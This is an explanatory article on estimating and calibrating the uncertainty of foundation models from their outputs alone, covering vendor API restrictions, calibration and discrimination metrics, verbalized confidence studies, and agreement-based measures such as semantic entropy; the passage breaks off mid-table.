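# Estimating and calibrating the uncertainty of foundation models from their outputs alone

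## What users can see, and what makes a confidence score trustworthy

Uncertainty estimation for foundation models means estimating how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and other people use for many tasks. The best known are language models such as GPT and Claude. Others include vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and tabular models, which make predictions from tables of data. Many long-established statistical methods for estimating uncertainty require access to a model's internals or a say in how it is built, and most users of commercial models have neither.

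When a pharmacist asks a commercial model whether two drugs interact, a wrong reply would be about as fluent as a correct one, and nothing on the screen shows how likely the reply is to be wrong. She could look up every answer, but then the model would save her very little time. A confidence score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, meant to express how likely a given answer is to be correct. It would help her choose which answers to check.

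Developers who build software on these models have the same problem. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer described using GPT-4o's token probabilities to judge how far to trust answers drawn from retrieved documents. When the developer switched to GPT-5 mini, the interface no longer supplied those probabilities. The developer had to remove the setting for them and asked whether anyone knew another way to score confidence.

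### Levels of access

The methods a user can apply depend first on what the user can see. With black-box access, the user can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), hidden states (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), gradients (how its output would change if the weights changed) or token probabilities. Anyone who types into a chat window has this kind of access, as do many companies that pay to use a model through an API.

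Some interfaces also return log-probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The interface usually returns the logarithm of the probability for the chosen token and for a few of the alternatives. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole text, so an answer with three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. This is the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true. The model divides probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris" even though they make the same claim.

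With fine-tuning access, the user uploads examples, the vendor adjusts the model to fit them, and the user queries the adjusted model through the same interface. A user could train a model this way to attach better confidence scores to its answers without seeing its weights. Full access means having the weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model, along with the hidden states, gradients and complete set of token probabilities. These levels of access are not strictly ordered, since a vendor may sell fine-tuning but withhold log-probabilities.

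Researchers often use only two categories. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, labels each method black-box or white-box. Its white-box group contains both Bayesian methods that need the weights and simple scores, such as the probability of the generated sequence, that anyone can compute from log-probabilities alone. This difference in access matters a great deal to users of commercial models, because a vendor can grant or withdraw log-probabilities with one change to its interface.

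### What the large vendors allow in late 2026

Three of the largest vendors have each restricted log-probabilities, sampling parameters, or both in their newest models. Sampling parameters control how the software picks each token. Temperature sets how random the choice is, top_p limits it to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability, and top_k limits it to a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

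Recent models produce intermediate working, called reasoning, before they answer. According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, a request with reasoning switched on must leave out temperature, top_p and log-probabilities. Developers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, or GPT-6.1 Sol, so no valid request to either of those last two models can include log-probabilities.

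In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, developers got the log-probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The requests they printed in full had reasoning set to none. Asking for two or more alternative tokens caused a server error on every model but GPT-5.1, although a later post reported success on GPT-5.4. If GPT-6 Luna follows the same pattern and returns log-probabilities only with reasoning off, its users have to choose between the two. Log-probabilities from the model with reasoning off are a poor guide to the answers it gives with reasoning on, because the two settings can produce different answers.

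Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists temperature, top_p and top_k among the settings that return an error. Anthropic documents the same error for Claude Sonnet 5 when any of them is set to a non-default value. OpenRouter, a reseller that passes requests on to many vendors' models, drops these parameters without an error message, so the claim that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting is true for its customers. An experimenter who raises the temperature through OpenRouter gets an ordinary answer and may report results for a setting that never took effect.

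The Sonnet 5.5 guide has no entry on log-probabilities. It covers the model's reasoning text, which Anthropic omits from responses by default, though developers can request a summary. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer can lead to a refusal, and Anthropic has a separate category for these refusals.

Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models and later removed them from newer ones. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced the feature for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* and recommended it for building more reliable applications. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user later reported that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now failed with the message that the model did not support log-probabilities. In another thread, *Missing logprobs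 support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, had tried both of Google's interfaces without success, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still worked. The reply to J_Kvt, the fullest answer so far, was that this was intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, and this one does not cover the Gemini 4 models, the first of which became generally available in October 2026.

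Using an older model is becoming less viable as a workaround. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, since December 1, 2026 Google has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A program that still requests the model on which J_Kvt could get log-probabilities therefore reaches a 3.X model.

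Google also deprecated the sampling parameters temperature, top_p and top_k on July 21, 2026, according to its release notes. On Gemini 3.6 Flash, the platform ignores any custom value for them, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The latest general-use Gemini models also no longer support the parameter for requesting several candidate answers at once. Firebase, Google's app-development platform, lists it as unsupported in *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese-language page on model configuration.

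According to Releasebot, Google released Gemini Decision 1, a model for yes-or-no, categorical and rubric decisions, on November 11, 2026, together with an interface called the Decisions API. Google describes the decisions as "calibrated", but its announcement contains no measurement to support this. The model also decides only among fixed options, so it does not help a user who wants to know how far to trust a paragraph of free text.

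### Repeated answers without a temperature setting

Even with these restrictions, a user can ask the same question many times. Since the model's software still picks tokens partly at random, the answers can differ, and the share that agree can serve as a rough confidence score. Without a setting that returns several answers at once, a user needs ten requests to get ten answers. Each request adds to the cost. Anthropic, for example, bills the hidden reasoning in every request at the same rate as visible output.

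What the user loses is control over the spread. Suppose that a model's answer is a single token, and that at temperature 1 it gives probability 0.8 to one answer and 0.2 to another. At temperature T the probability of answer i becomes

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

In this example, the favoured answer appears about 94% of the time at temperature 0.5, 80% at temperature 1 and 67% at temperature 2. The model is the same in each case, but the agreement a user measures depends on a setting that the vendor now chooses. The effect is harder to calculate for a real answer, which runs over many tokens and often follows long hidden reasoning.

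The vendor's choice may not be public either. One participant in the thread on GPT-5.2 claimed that OpenAI once fixed top_p at 0.98 and rejected any other value. A cut-off like that would keep users from seeing the rarest tokens. Users can still reword a question, and Ou and colleagues list several black-box methods that vary the input. Rewording makes the answers vary more, but it can also change what the question means.

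### Intrinsic and extrinsic methods

The loss of these settings matters less to a developer who can design a model to estimate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification 360*, a paper on IBM's open-source toolkit, Ghosh, Liao and colleagues (2021) classify methods by whether the model was designed to do this. Intrinsic methods, where it was, produce an uncertainty estimate along with each prediction. A Bayesian neural network, for example, keeps a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Where the training data leave the weights undetermined, different draws of the weights give different predictions, and the size of the differences is the uncertainty estimate. Quantile regression, another of their examples, predicts the limits of a range directly.

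Extrinsic methods estimate uncertainty after training, for a model with no built-in measure of it. One method is to train a second model, called a meta-model, to predict how reliable the first model's outputs are. Platt scaling and isotonic regression instead use labelled examples to fit a curve that converts raw scores into better probabilities, which is called recalibration.

Someone who uses a commercial model through its interface is limited to extrinsic methods, unless the vendor has done the intrinsic work, as Google may have done for Gemini Decision 1. Even an extrinsic method may need more than black-box access. For example, one of the meta-model techniques that Ghosh and colleagues cite uses data from the base model's internal layers, which may be very useful but isn't available to black-box users.

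### Two kinds of uncertainty

A confidence score also needs to specify what the uncertainty is about. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Ou and colleagues give the examples of specialised technical knowledge and events after the end of training. More training data can reduce it, as can a search tool that supplies the missing document. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world itself. If a user asks for a name for a story character, many answers are equally good, and further training would not leave only one. The result of a fair coin toss tomorrow is uncertain in the same way.

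Uncertainty inherent in a question and uncertainty from missing knowledge can look the same in a model's outputs. A model may give five different names for a character or five different dates for an obscure battle, but only the dates include mistakes. Similarly, a confidence score of 0.5 may describe a coin toss, which nobody could predict better, or a gap in knowledge that a quick search would fill. Users need to know which it is when deciding whether to look for more information.

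Ou and colleagues consider the division too crude for language models because it does not show where the variation arises. They write the output as y = f(P(x, θ)), where x is the input, θ the weights, P the series of token probabilities, and f the procedure that turns those probabilities into text. Variation can enter at any of these four points. The scheme helps developers locate a fault, but a black-box user can only change x and observe y, and cannot directly separate the effects of θ, P and f. The older division is still more practical for that user, as long as no one expects a single number to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

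### Calibration and discrimination

A user can tell a good confidence score from a bad one by testing two properties, and a score can have either without the other.

Calibration is agreement between confidence scores and observed accuracy. About 80% of answers that score 0.8 should be correct, and the same should hold for every other score. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of its numerical scale. The pharmacist needs calibration to know how much risk she takes in accepting an answer, and discrimination to decide which answers to check first.

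The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Ghosh and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht. An evaluator first sorts n answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin k the evaluator counts the answers, nₖ, and computes the share that are correct, accₖ, and the average score, confₖ. The ECE is the average gap between the last two, with each bin weighted by its size:

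ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Zero is the best possible value, though the result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins.

The Brier score is older. It comes from a 1950 paper on the verification of weather forecasts, and it needs no bins. If cᵢ is the score of answer i, and yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then

Brier = (1 / n) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is again better. The score depends on both properties, so a high score alone does not show which one is poor.

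For discrimination alone the standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An evaluator pairs each of the P correct answers with each of the N incorrect ones, counts the pairs W in which the correct answer scores higher and the pairs T in which the two tie, and computes

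AUROC = (W + T/2) / (P · N)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged.

A small example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and gets three right in each group.

For the ECE, the first group has an average score of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6, a gap of 0.3. The second group has no gap. Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

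In the first group, each correct answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and each incorrect one 0.81, for a total of 1.65. In the second group, each correct answer contributes 0.16 and each incorrect one 0.36, for a total of 1.20. The Brier score is the combined total of 2.85 divided by the ten answers, or 0.285.

The AUROC compares every correct answer with every incorrect one, so six correct and four incorrect answers give 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score (0.9 against 0.6) in six pairs and the lower score in another six, and the remaining twelve are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5. The score ranks answers no better than chance, even though it takes two distinct values.

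Suppose the original score is replaced with a constant 0.6 for every answer. Six of the ten answers are correct, so the average score matches the accuracy exactly and the ECE is 0. The Brier score falls to (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. The constant score is perfectly calibrated on these ten questions but does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Recalibrating the original score on these ten answers would produce the same constant, because both groups are right 60% of the time.

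In the opposite case, each of the six correct answers gets a score of 0.2 and each of the four incorrect ones gets 0.1.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 if correct, 0.1 if incorrect | 0.52 | 0.388 | 1 |

The last row has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, but it is the only one whose scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration could fix it completely by mapping 0.2 to 1 and 0.1 to 0. It can't do the same for the constant score, because answers with the same score before recalibration still have the same score afterward.

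Suppose an unnoticed error costs the pharmacist $100, and checking an answer costs $20 and always catches the error. She should then check any answer whose probability of being correct is below 0.8. With the original score, she accepts the five answers at 0.9, two of which are wrong, and checks the other five, for a total of $300. With the constant score, she checks all ten and pays $200. Because that score is calibrated, she no longer accepts wrong answers, but because it doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers, she also checks the six correct ones. The recalibrated version of the third score does discriminate between them, so she checks only the four wrong answers and pays $80.

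Ghosh and colleagues advise against trusting poorly calibrated uncertainties or showing them to users. This is a sound minimum standard, but the constant score would meet it. Their toolkit also includes curves that plot the error rate against the share of answers a system declines to give, and these would show no benefit from the constant score.

Researchers disagree about how to obtain a score with both properties from outside a model. Some think a model can report its own confidence when asked, while others think agreement among repeated answers is the better sign. A third group argues that confidence must be learned from labelled outcomes, a fourth that users need error guarantees rather than scores, and a fifth that outputs alone are not enough. Their main disputes are about whether outputs can reveal errors that a model repeats, whether an estimate stays valid when the questions or the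 model change, whether the standard scores measure trustworthiness, and whether the methods work beyond short answers.

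## The view that a model can report its own confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to state one along with its answer, as a number or in words. Researchers call this verbalized confidence. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans gave "61%" and "medium confidence" as examples, and distinguished them from two scores that they computed from log-probabilities.

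Asking a model for its confidence takes one request, while measuring agreement among repeated answers may take ten. Asking works through any interface that returns text, including those of GPT-6 Astra, which supplies no log-probabilities, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rejects temperature settings. The pharmacist can compare the stated confidence directly with her threshold of 0.8.

A stated confidence score also applies to the claim rather than its wording. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word is likely given the words before it, so the token probabilities can be high even though the claim is false.

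The most ambitious argument for this view is that a model's internal state may contain more information about its answer than the text shows. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fitted a simple classifier to the hidden states of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.837. A black-box user can't see hidden states, but the model computes its stated confidence from them, so the right prompt might elicit some of that information.

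### How to ask

Suppose a user wants to know the capital of Australia. The sample replies below are illustrations of the format, not real outputs.

In the simplest version, the user asks for a short explanation, then an answer, then a confidence from 0 to 100. A reply might be "Explanation: Sydney is the largest city, but the federal parliament sits in Canberra. Answer: Canberra. Confidence: 90." A program finds the number and divides it by 100. The explanation comes first so the model has worked through the question before it writes the number.

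Xiong and colleagues also tried two variations. In one, the user pastes the question and answer into a separate conversation and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. This was inspired by how people often find mistakes more easily in someone else's work. In the other, the model gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the user multiplies them. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so longer reasoning tends to lower the score.

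Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked models for several candidate answers with a probability for each. A reply might be "G1: Canberra, P1: 0.80. G2: Sydney, P2: 0.15. G3: Melbourne, P3: 0.02." The user takes the most probable candidate as the answer and its probability as the confidence score. The prompt doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 1, and in this example they add up to 0.97.

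In a full distribution, the probabilities must sum to 1, and one entry must cover all the answers the model has not listed: "Canberra: 0.80. Sydney: 0.14. Melbourne: 0.02. None of the above: 0.04." If the probabilities don't sum to 1, the program divides each by their total.

The last entry, "none of the above", may be the least reliable. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the final option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and both accuracy and calibration fell. Even their largest model chose the option too rarely, and adding worked examples to the prompt did not fix this. They measured token probabilities in 2022 models, so the confidence numbers that current models state in their answers may behave differently. A user with some labelled questions can check whether "none of the above" is right as often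 as its probability implies.

The model can also express its confidence in words, using a list of expressions supplied by the user that runs from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". A reply might be "Guess: Canberra. Confidence: Highly likely." Tian and colleagues converted each expression to a number using a survey of 123 people. They also tried using the accuracy they measured for each expression on labelled questions instead.

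A looser method lets the model hedge in its own words and has a second model convert the hedges into a score. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave the second model a few examples, in which an answer that begins "I think" gets 0.8 and one with "I'm not really sure about this" and "may be" gets 0.6. Any such conversion is approximate. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models rank probability words in much the same order as people do, but do not match human calibration.

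### Why comparing candidates should help

Only one of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne can be the capital, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If the model gives Sydney 0.3, it can consistently give Canberra at most 0.7. A prompt that asks for one guess doesn't require the model to assign any probability to Sydney. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where experiments found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternative answers before responding.

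Their results on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, fit this explanation. ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.234 with one guess, 0.132 with two, and 0.065 with four. GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.201 with one guess to 0.056 with four.

Asking for four guesses instead of one hardly changed how well the models' confidence ranked their answers. Tian and colleagues measured this by accepting answers in order of confidence and averaging the accuracy as more were accepted. With four guesses, this average rose from 0.744 to 0.763 for ChatGPT and fell from 0.843 to 0.815 for GPT-4. The extra guesses lowered confidence scores that were too high but did little to show which answers were wrong. Xiong and colleagues found a larger benefit on GPT-3.5, where asking for several guesses gave an average AUROC of 0.652 over five datasets, compared with 0.564 for a single answer after step-by-step reasoning.

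### What the early studies found

The first evidence for self-evaluation came from token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer a question, then showed the model the question with its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. Their score, P(True), was the probability the model assigned to the token for "true".

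For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. Calibration was poor without worked examples in the prompt, with most scores close to 0.5, and improved with twenty examples. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on short-answer tasks. A user without access to log-probabilities must approximate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question many times and counting the replies.

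Most of those models had not gone through post-training, the stage in which a developer adjusts a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration before and after this stage on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 gave to each answer option generally matched how often that option was right. Afterwards, the match was significantly worse. The plot covers only token probabilities, so it does not show how well calibrated GPT-4 would have been if asked to state its confidence as a percentage.

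Tian and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for concentrating probability on the preferred answer, not for matching how often each answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison of three versions of the open-weight model Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

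If post-training distorts a model's token probabilities, the confidence it states as a number might be more reliable. Tian and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, many of which involve common misconceptions. On trivia, a single stated probability had an ECE of 0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.024 for GPT-4, compared with 0.140 and 0.078 for the models' answer probabilities.

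Because many of the models were closed, Tian and colleagues estimated the models' own probabilities by sampling ten answers to each question and using the share that gave the most common one. They found that stated confidence was generally better calibrated than this agreement among ten answers, but they did not compare it with log-probabilities read from the interface. On the science questions, however, Claude 1's single stated number was less well calibrated than the sampled estimate, with an ECE of 0.265 against 0.216.

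Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same year. They tested five models on eight datasets, on subjects including arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. Most stated confidence scores fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. With the simplest prompt, average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also had the best average AUROC, but it was only 0.627.

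The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that nearly always states 90% confidence will look well calibrated on trivia that it gets 90% right, and badly overconfident on law questions that it gets half right. For example, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4, using step-by-step reasoning, answered 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but a user could not have told the wrong answers from the right ones by their scores, because the scores were all the same.

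### Eighty models on one test

Tao and colleagues compared numerical confidence ratings, hedging language and token probabilities as measures of confidence in 80 models. The models whose size was public had between 0.6 billion and 671 billion weights. The researchers tested every model on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with about 12,000 questions. They used a single prompt to request a short explanation with suitable hedging, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, so all three scores came from the same response.

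For token probabilities, Tao and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the n tokens in the response and converted the average back to a probability. This equals p^(1/n), where p is the probability of the whole response. For hedging, they deleted the stated number and had Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, rate how certain the remaining text sounded.

Hedging did best on average, improving both ECE and AUROC by about 10% over the next best method. But results differed greatly between weak and strong models, as these six models show. A dash means the study has no token probabilities for that model.

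| Model | Accuracy | AUROC: number | AUROC: tokens | AUROC: hedging | ECE: number | ECE: tokens | ECE: hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.175 | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.754 | 0.782 | 0.694 | 0.298 |
| o1-mini | 0.713 | 0.776 | – | 0.777 | 0.218 | – | 0.210 |
| Grok 3 beta | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.755 | – | 0.747 | 0.119 | – | 0.118 |
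| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.846 | 0.776 | – | 0.741 | 0.055 | – | 0.094 |

For Gemma 3 1B, the hedging score ranks answers well, but the stated number is nearly useless. Tao and colleagues attribute such results in small models to responses that ignore the instructions. The judge rates these responses as uncertain, and many happen to be wrong, so the hedging score detects failures to follow the prompt. For the five stronger models in the table, the stated number ranks answers about as well as hedging or slightly better.

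The hedging score may be unreliable for other reasons too. Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of responses on average because a program could not extract an answer or a score. The judge was also given each question, so it could have scored answers lower when it identified them as wrong, whatever their tone. Tao and colleagues tested the judge on sentences whose truth nobody could know, such as a claim that someone's boss owns a blue car. It ranked the hedging words sensibly, but this test could not show whether the judge used its own knowledge on exam questions.

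The study also found that post-training improved all three scores in the Qwen3 models, which seems to conflict with the results for GPT-4 and Mistral. The prompt may explain the conflict, because a base model that has not been trained to follow instructions is likely to fill in a confidence field badly, even if its token probabilities on lettered options are well calibrated.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current flagship models may do better. A user who wants a confidence estimate from a strong model can reasonably ask the model for one instead of using a separate judge.

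### Scores stuck near the maximum

Small models often state nearly the same confidence for everything. In Cacioli's study, Gemma 3 4B stated close to the maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions, although it answered only 57.2% of them correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of its first-token probabilities, which measures how widely they spread over the possible tokens, did better at 0.701.

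Cacioli tried to close this gap by training, in a preregistered experiment. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set a target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer followed by the target confidence. He planned to train only on questions where the most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn from false answers.

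Training on the filtered questions made the model worse. AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, and 98.4% of scores were near the maximum. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all of those with low targets. The target for almost every remaining question was 95%, so the model learned to state that number.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. When he retrained with the targets shuffled among the questions as a control, AUROC stayed at chance (0.501), so practice with the format does not explain the gain. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616.

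The rescued model still doesn't state graded probabilities. It gave 5% to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were correct, and 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were correct. Its accuracy on trivia was also 7.5 points lower than before training. This was an unplanned analysis of one small model with one random seed, so it needs replication. The explanation for the original failure, that a model cannot learn when to report low confidence from examples that almost never report it, is more convincing.

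The targets also depended on an answer key, because Cacioli counted correct answers rather than matching ones. He reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal, but a user who counts agreement without an answer key should not expect to reach it, since ten identical wrong answers look the same as ten identical right ones.

### Rewarding an honest number

A developer can also train on a penalty that makes honesty the best policy. Suppose that an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence c. Its expected squared error, the quantity that the Brier score averages, is

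p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on c, so the penalty is smallest when c = p. If p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.40 for a stated confidence of 1 and 0.24 for a stated confidence of 0.6. A reward based only on whether the answer is correct would not depend on the stated confidence.

The squared-error penalty can't be the whole reward, though, because a model could avoid it completely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. In reinforcement learning, a developer can add 1 for each correct answer and subtract the squared error. If the model states the true probability p that its answer is correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's true probability.

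ConfTuner, a 2025 method that Cacioli cites, fine-tunes models with a Brier-style objective of this kind. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to the probabilities a model assigns to answers, not to numbers it states. Calibration-aware fine-tuning cut a DPO-trained model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.024. Training on the calibration term alone cut the error almost to zero, but accuracy was then 25%, the same as random guessing.

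Users cannot run any of this training on a closed model themselves, because it uses gradients to change the weights. If a vendor sells fine-tuning, a user could upload answers with target percentages, much as Cacioli did, but the vendor decides which models and training methods to offer. Users without fine-tuning have to accept the stated confidence that the vendor's own training produced.

### A manner of speaking

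The main objection to asking a model for its confidence is that it may have learned to give such numbers from human writing, and people who write "I'm 90% sure" have rarely calculated anything. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate human expressions of confidence, and cite earlier work that found similar patterns in training text. The round numbers between 80% and 100% fit this explanation.

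Defenders reply that stated confidence can be badly scaled and still rank answers by how likely they are to be right. The 80-model study supports them. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.218 for o1-mini and 0.055 for DeepSeek Reasoner, but an AUROC of 0.776 for both. If it were only a habit of speech, unrelated to whether the answer was right, the AUROC would have been 0.5.

Research on model internals also suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects more than habit. Cacioli cites work by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model computes its confidence while producing the answer and retrieves it later. This stored signal explains variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not explain. He also cites Zhao and colleagues, who identified circuits that inflate stated confidence on wrong answers. The same model could therefore have both a real confidence signal and a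 learned habit of overstatement.

Good calibration after rescaling is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can report its own confidence. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5 mini's stated confidence on one text-rating task had an ECE of 0.624, which Platt scaling cut to 0.005. The Brier score after scaling was 0.130. If about 15% of the answers were correct, giving every answer the same confidence of 0.154 would produce that Brier score too, since 0.154 × 0.846 ≈ 0.130. So the low ECE doesn't show that the original scores were any higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

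The defenders' reply also holds only if the numbers vary. GPT-4 gave 100% on every mathematics problem, which provides no ranking of its answers, and Gemma's near-constant scores provide very little. Before relying on stated confidence, a user should test the model on a few hundred questions with known answers to see how many different numbers it gives and whether the lower ones go with more mistakes.

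## The view that agreement among repeated answers shows confidence

Even when a model states 100% confidence in every answer, a user can ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. Supporters of this method argue that how much the answers agree is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. If the model lacks the fact it needs, random token sampling tends to produce different answers on different attempts.

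Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define confabulations as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, although the instructions are identical. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* similarly argues that incompatible answers to one factual question indicate that the model has no stable belief about it.

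Measuring agreement requires neither log-probabilities nor labelled answers, so the same procedure works on a new model when the vendor retires the old one. Agreement is less useful for questions with many good answers, such as what to name a character, because disagreement doesn't indicate error then. It can also mislead, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time.

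### From five answers to one score

The user sends the same question K times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. If the answers are numbers or lettered options, a program can compare them directly. Let aᵢ be the i-th answer and â the most common one. Self-consistency is the share of answers that match the most common one:

SC = (1 / K) · Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = â]

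The term in brackets counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Free text needs an extra step, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A separate, much smaller natural language inference model can judge entailment. It takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

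Suppose the pharmacist asks about sotorasib five times and gets these replies: "KRAS G12C", "It targets the KRAS G12C mutation", "Sotorasib inhibits KRAS G12C", "KRAS G12D" and "EGFR". The entailment model should put the first three in one group and each of the other two in its own group. The largest group has three of the five replies, so self-consistency is 3/5, or 0.6.

Semantic entropy uses the sizes of all the groups. If group g contains n_g of the K answers, its share is p_g = n_g / K, and

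H = −Σ_g p_g · ln p_g

In this example, H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning, and ln 5, or about 1.61, if they all had different meanings. Comparing wording instead of meaning would also give 1.61 here, because no two answers are worded identically.

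Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. The standard version uses the model's token probabilities to estimate how likely each meaning is. The formula above is a black-box version that uses counts instead. Farquhar and colleagues developed it for GPT-4, whose interface did not return probabilities at the time. They found that it performed about as well as the standard version on models where they could compare the two.

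Five answers can fall into groups in only seven ways:

| Group sizes | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
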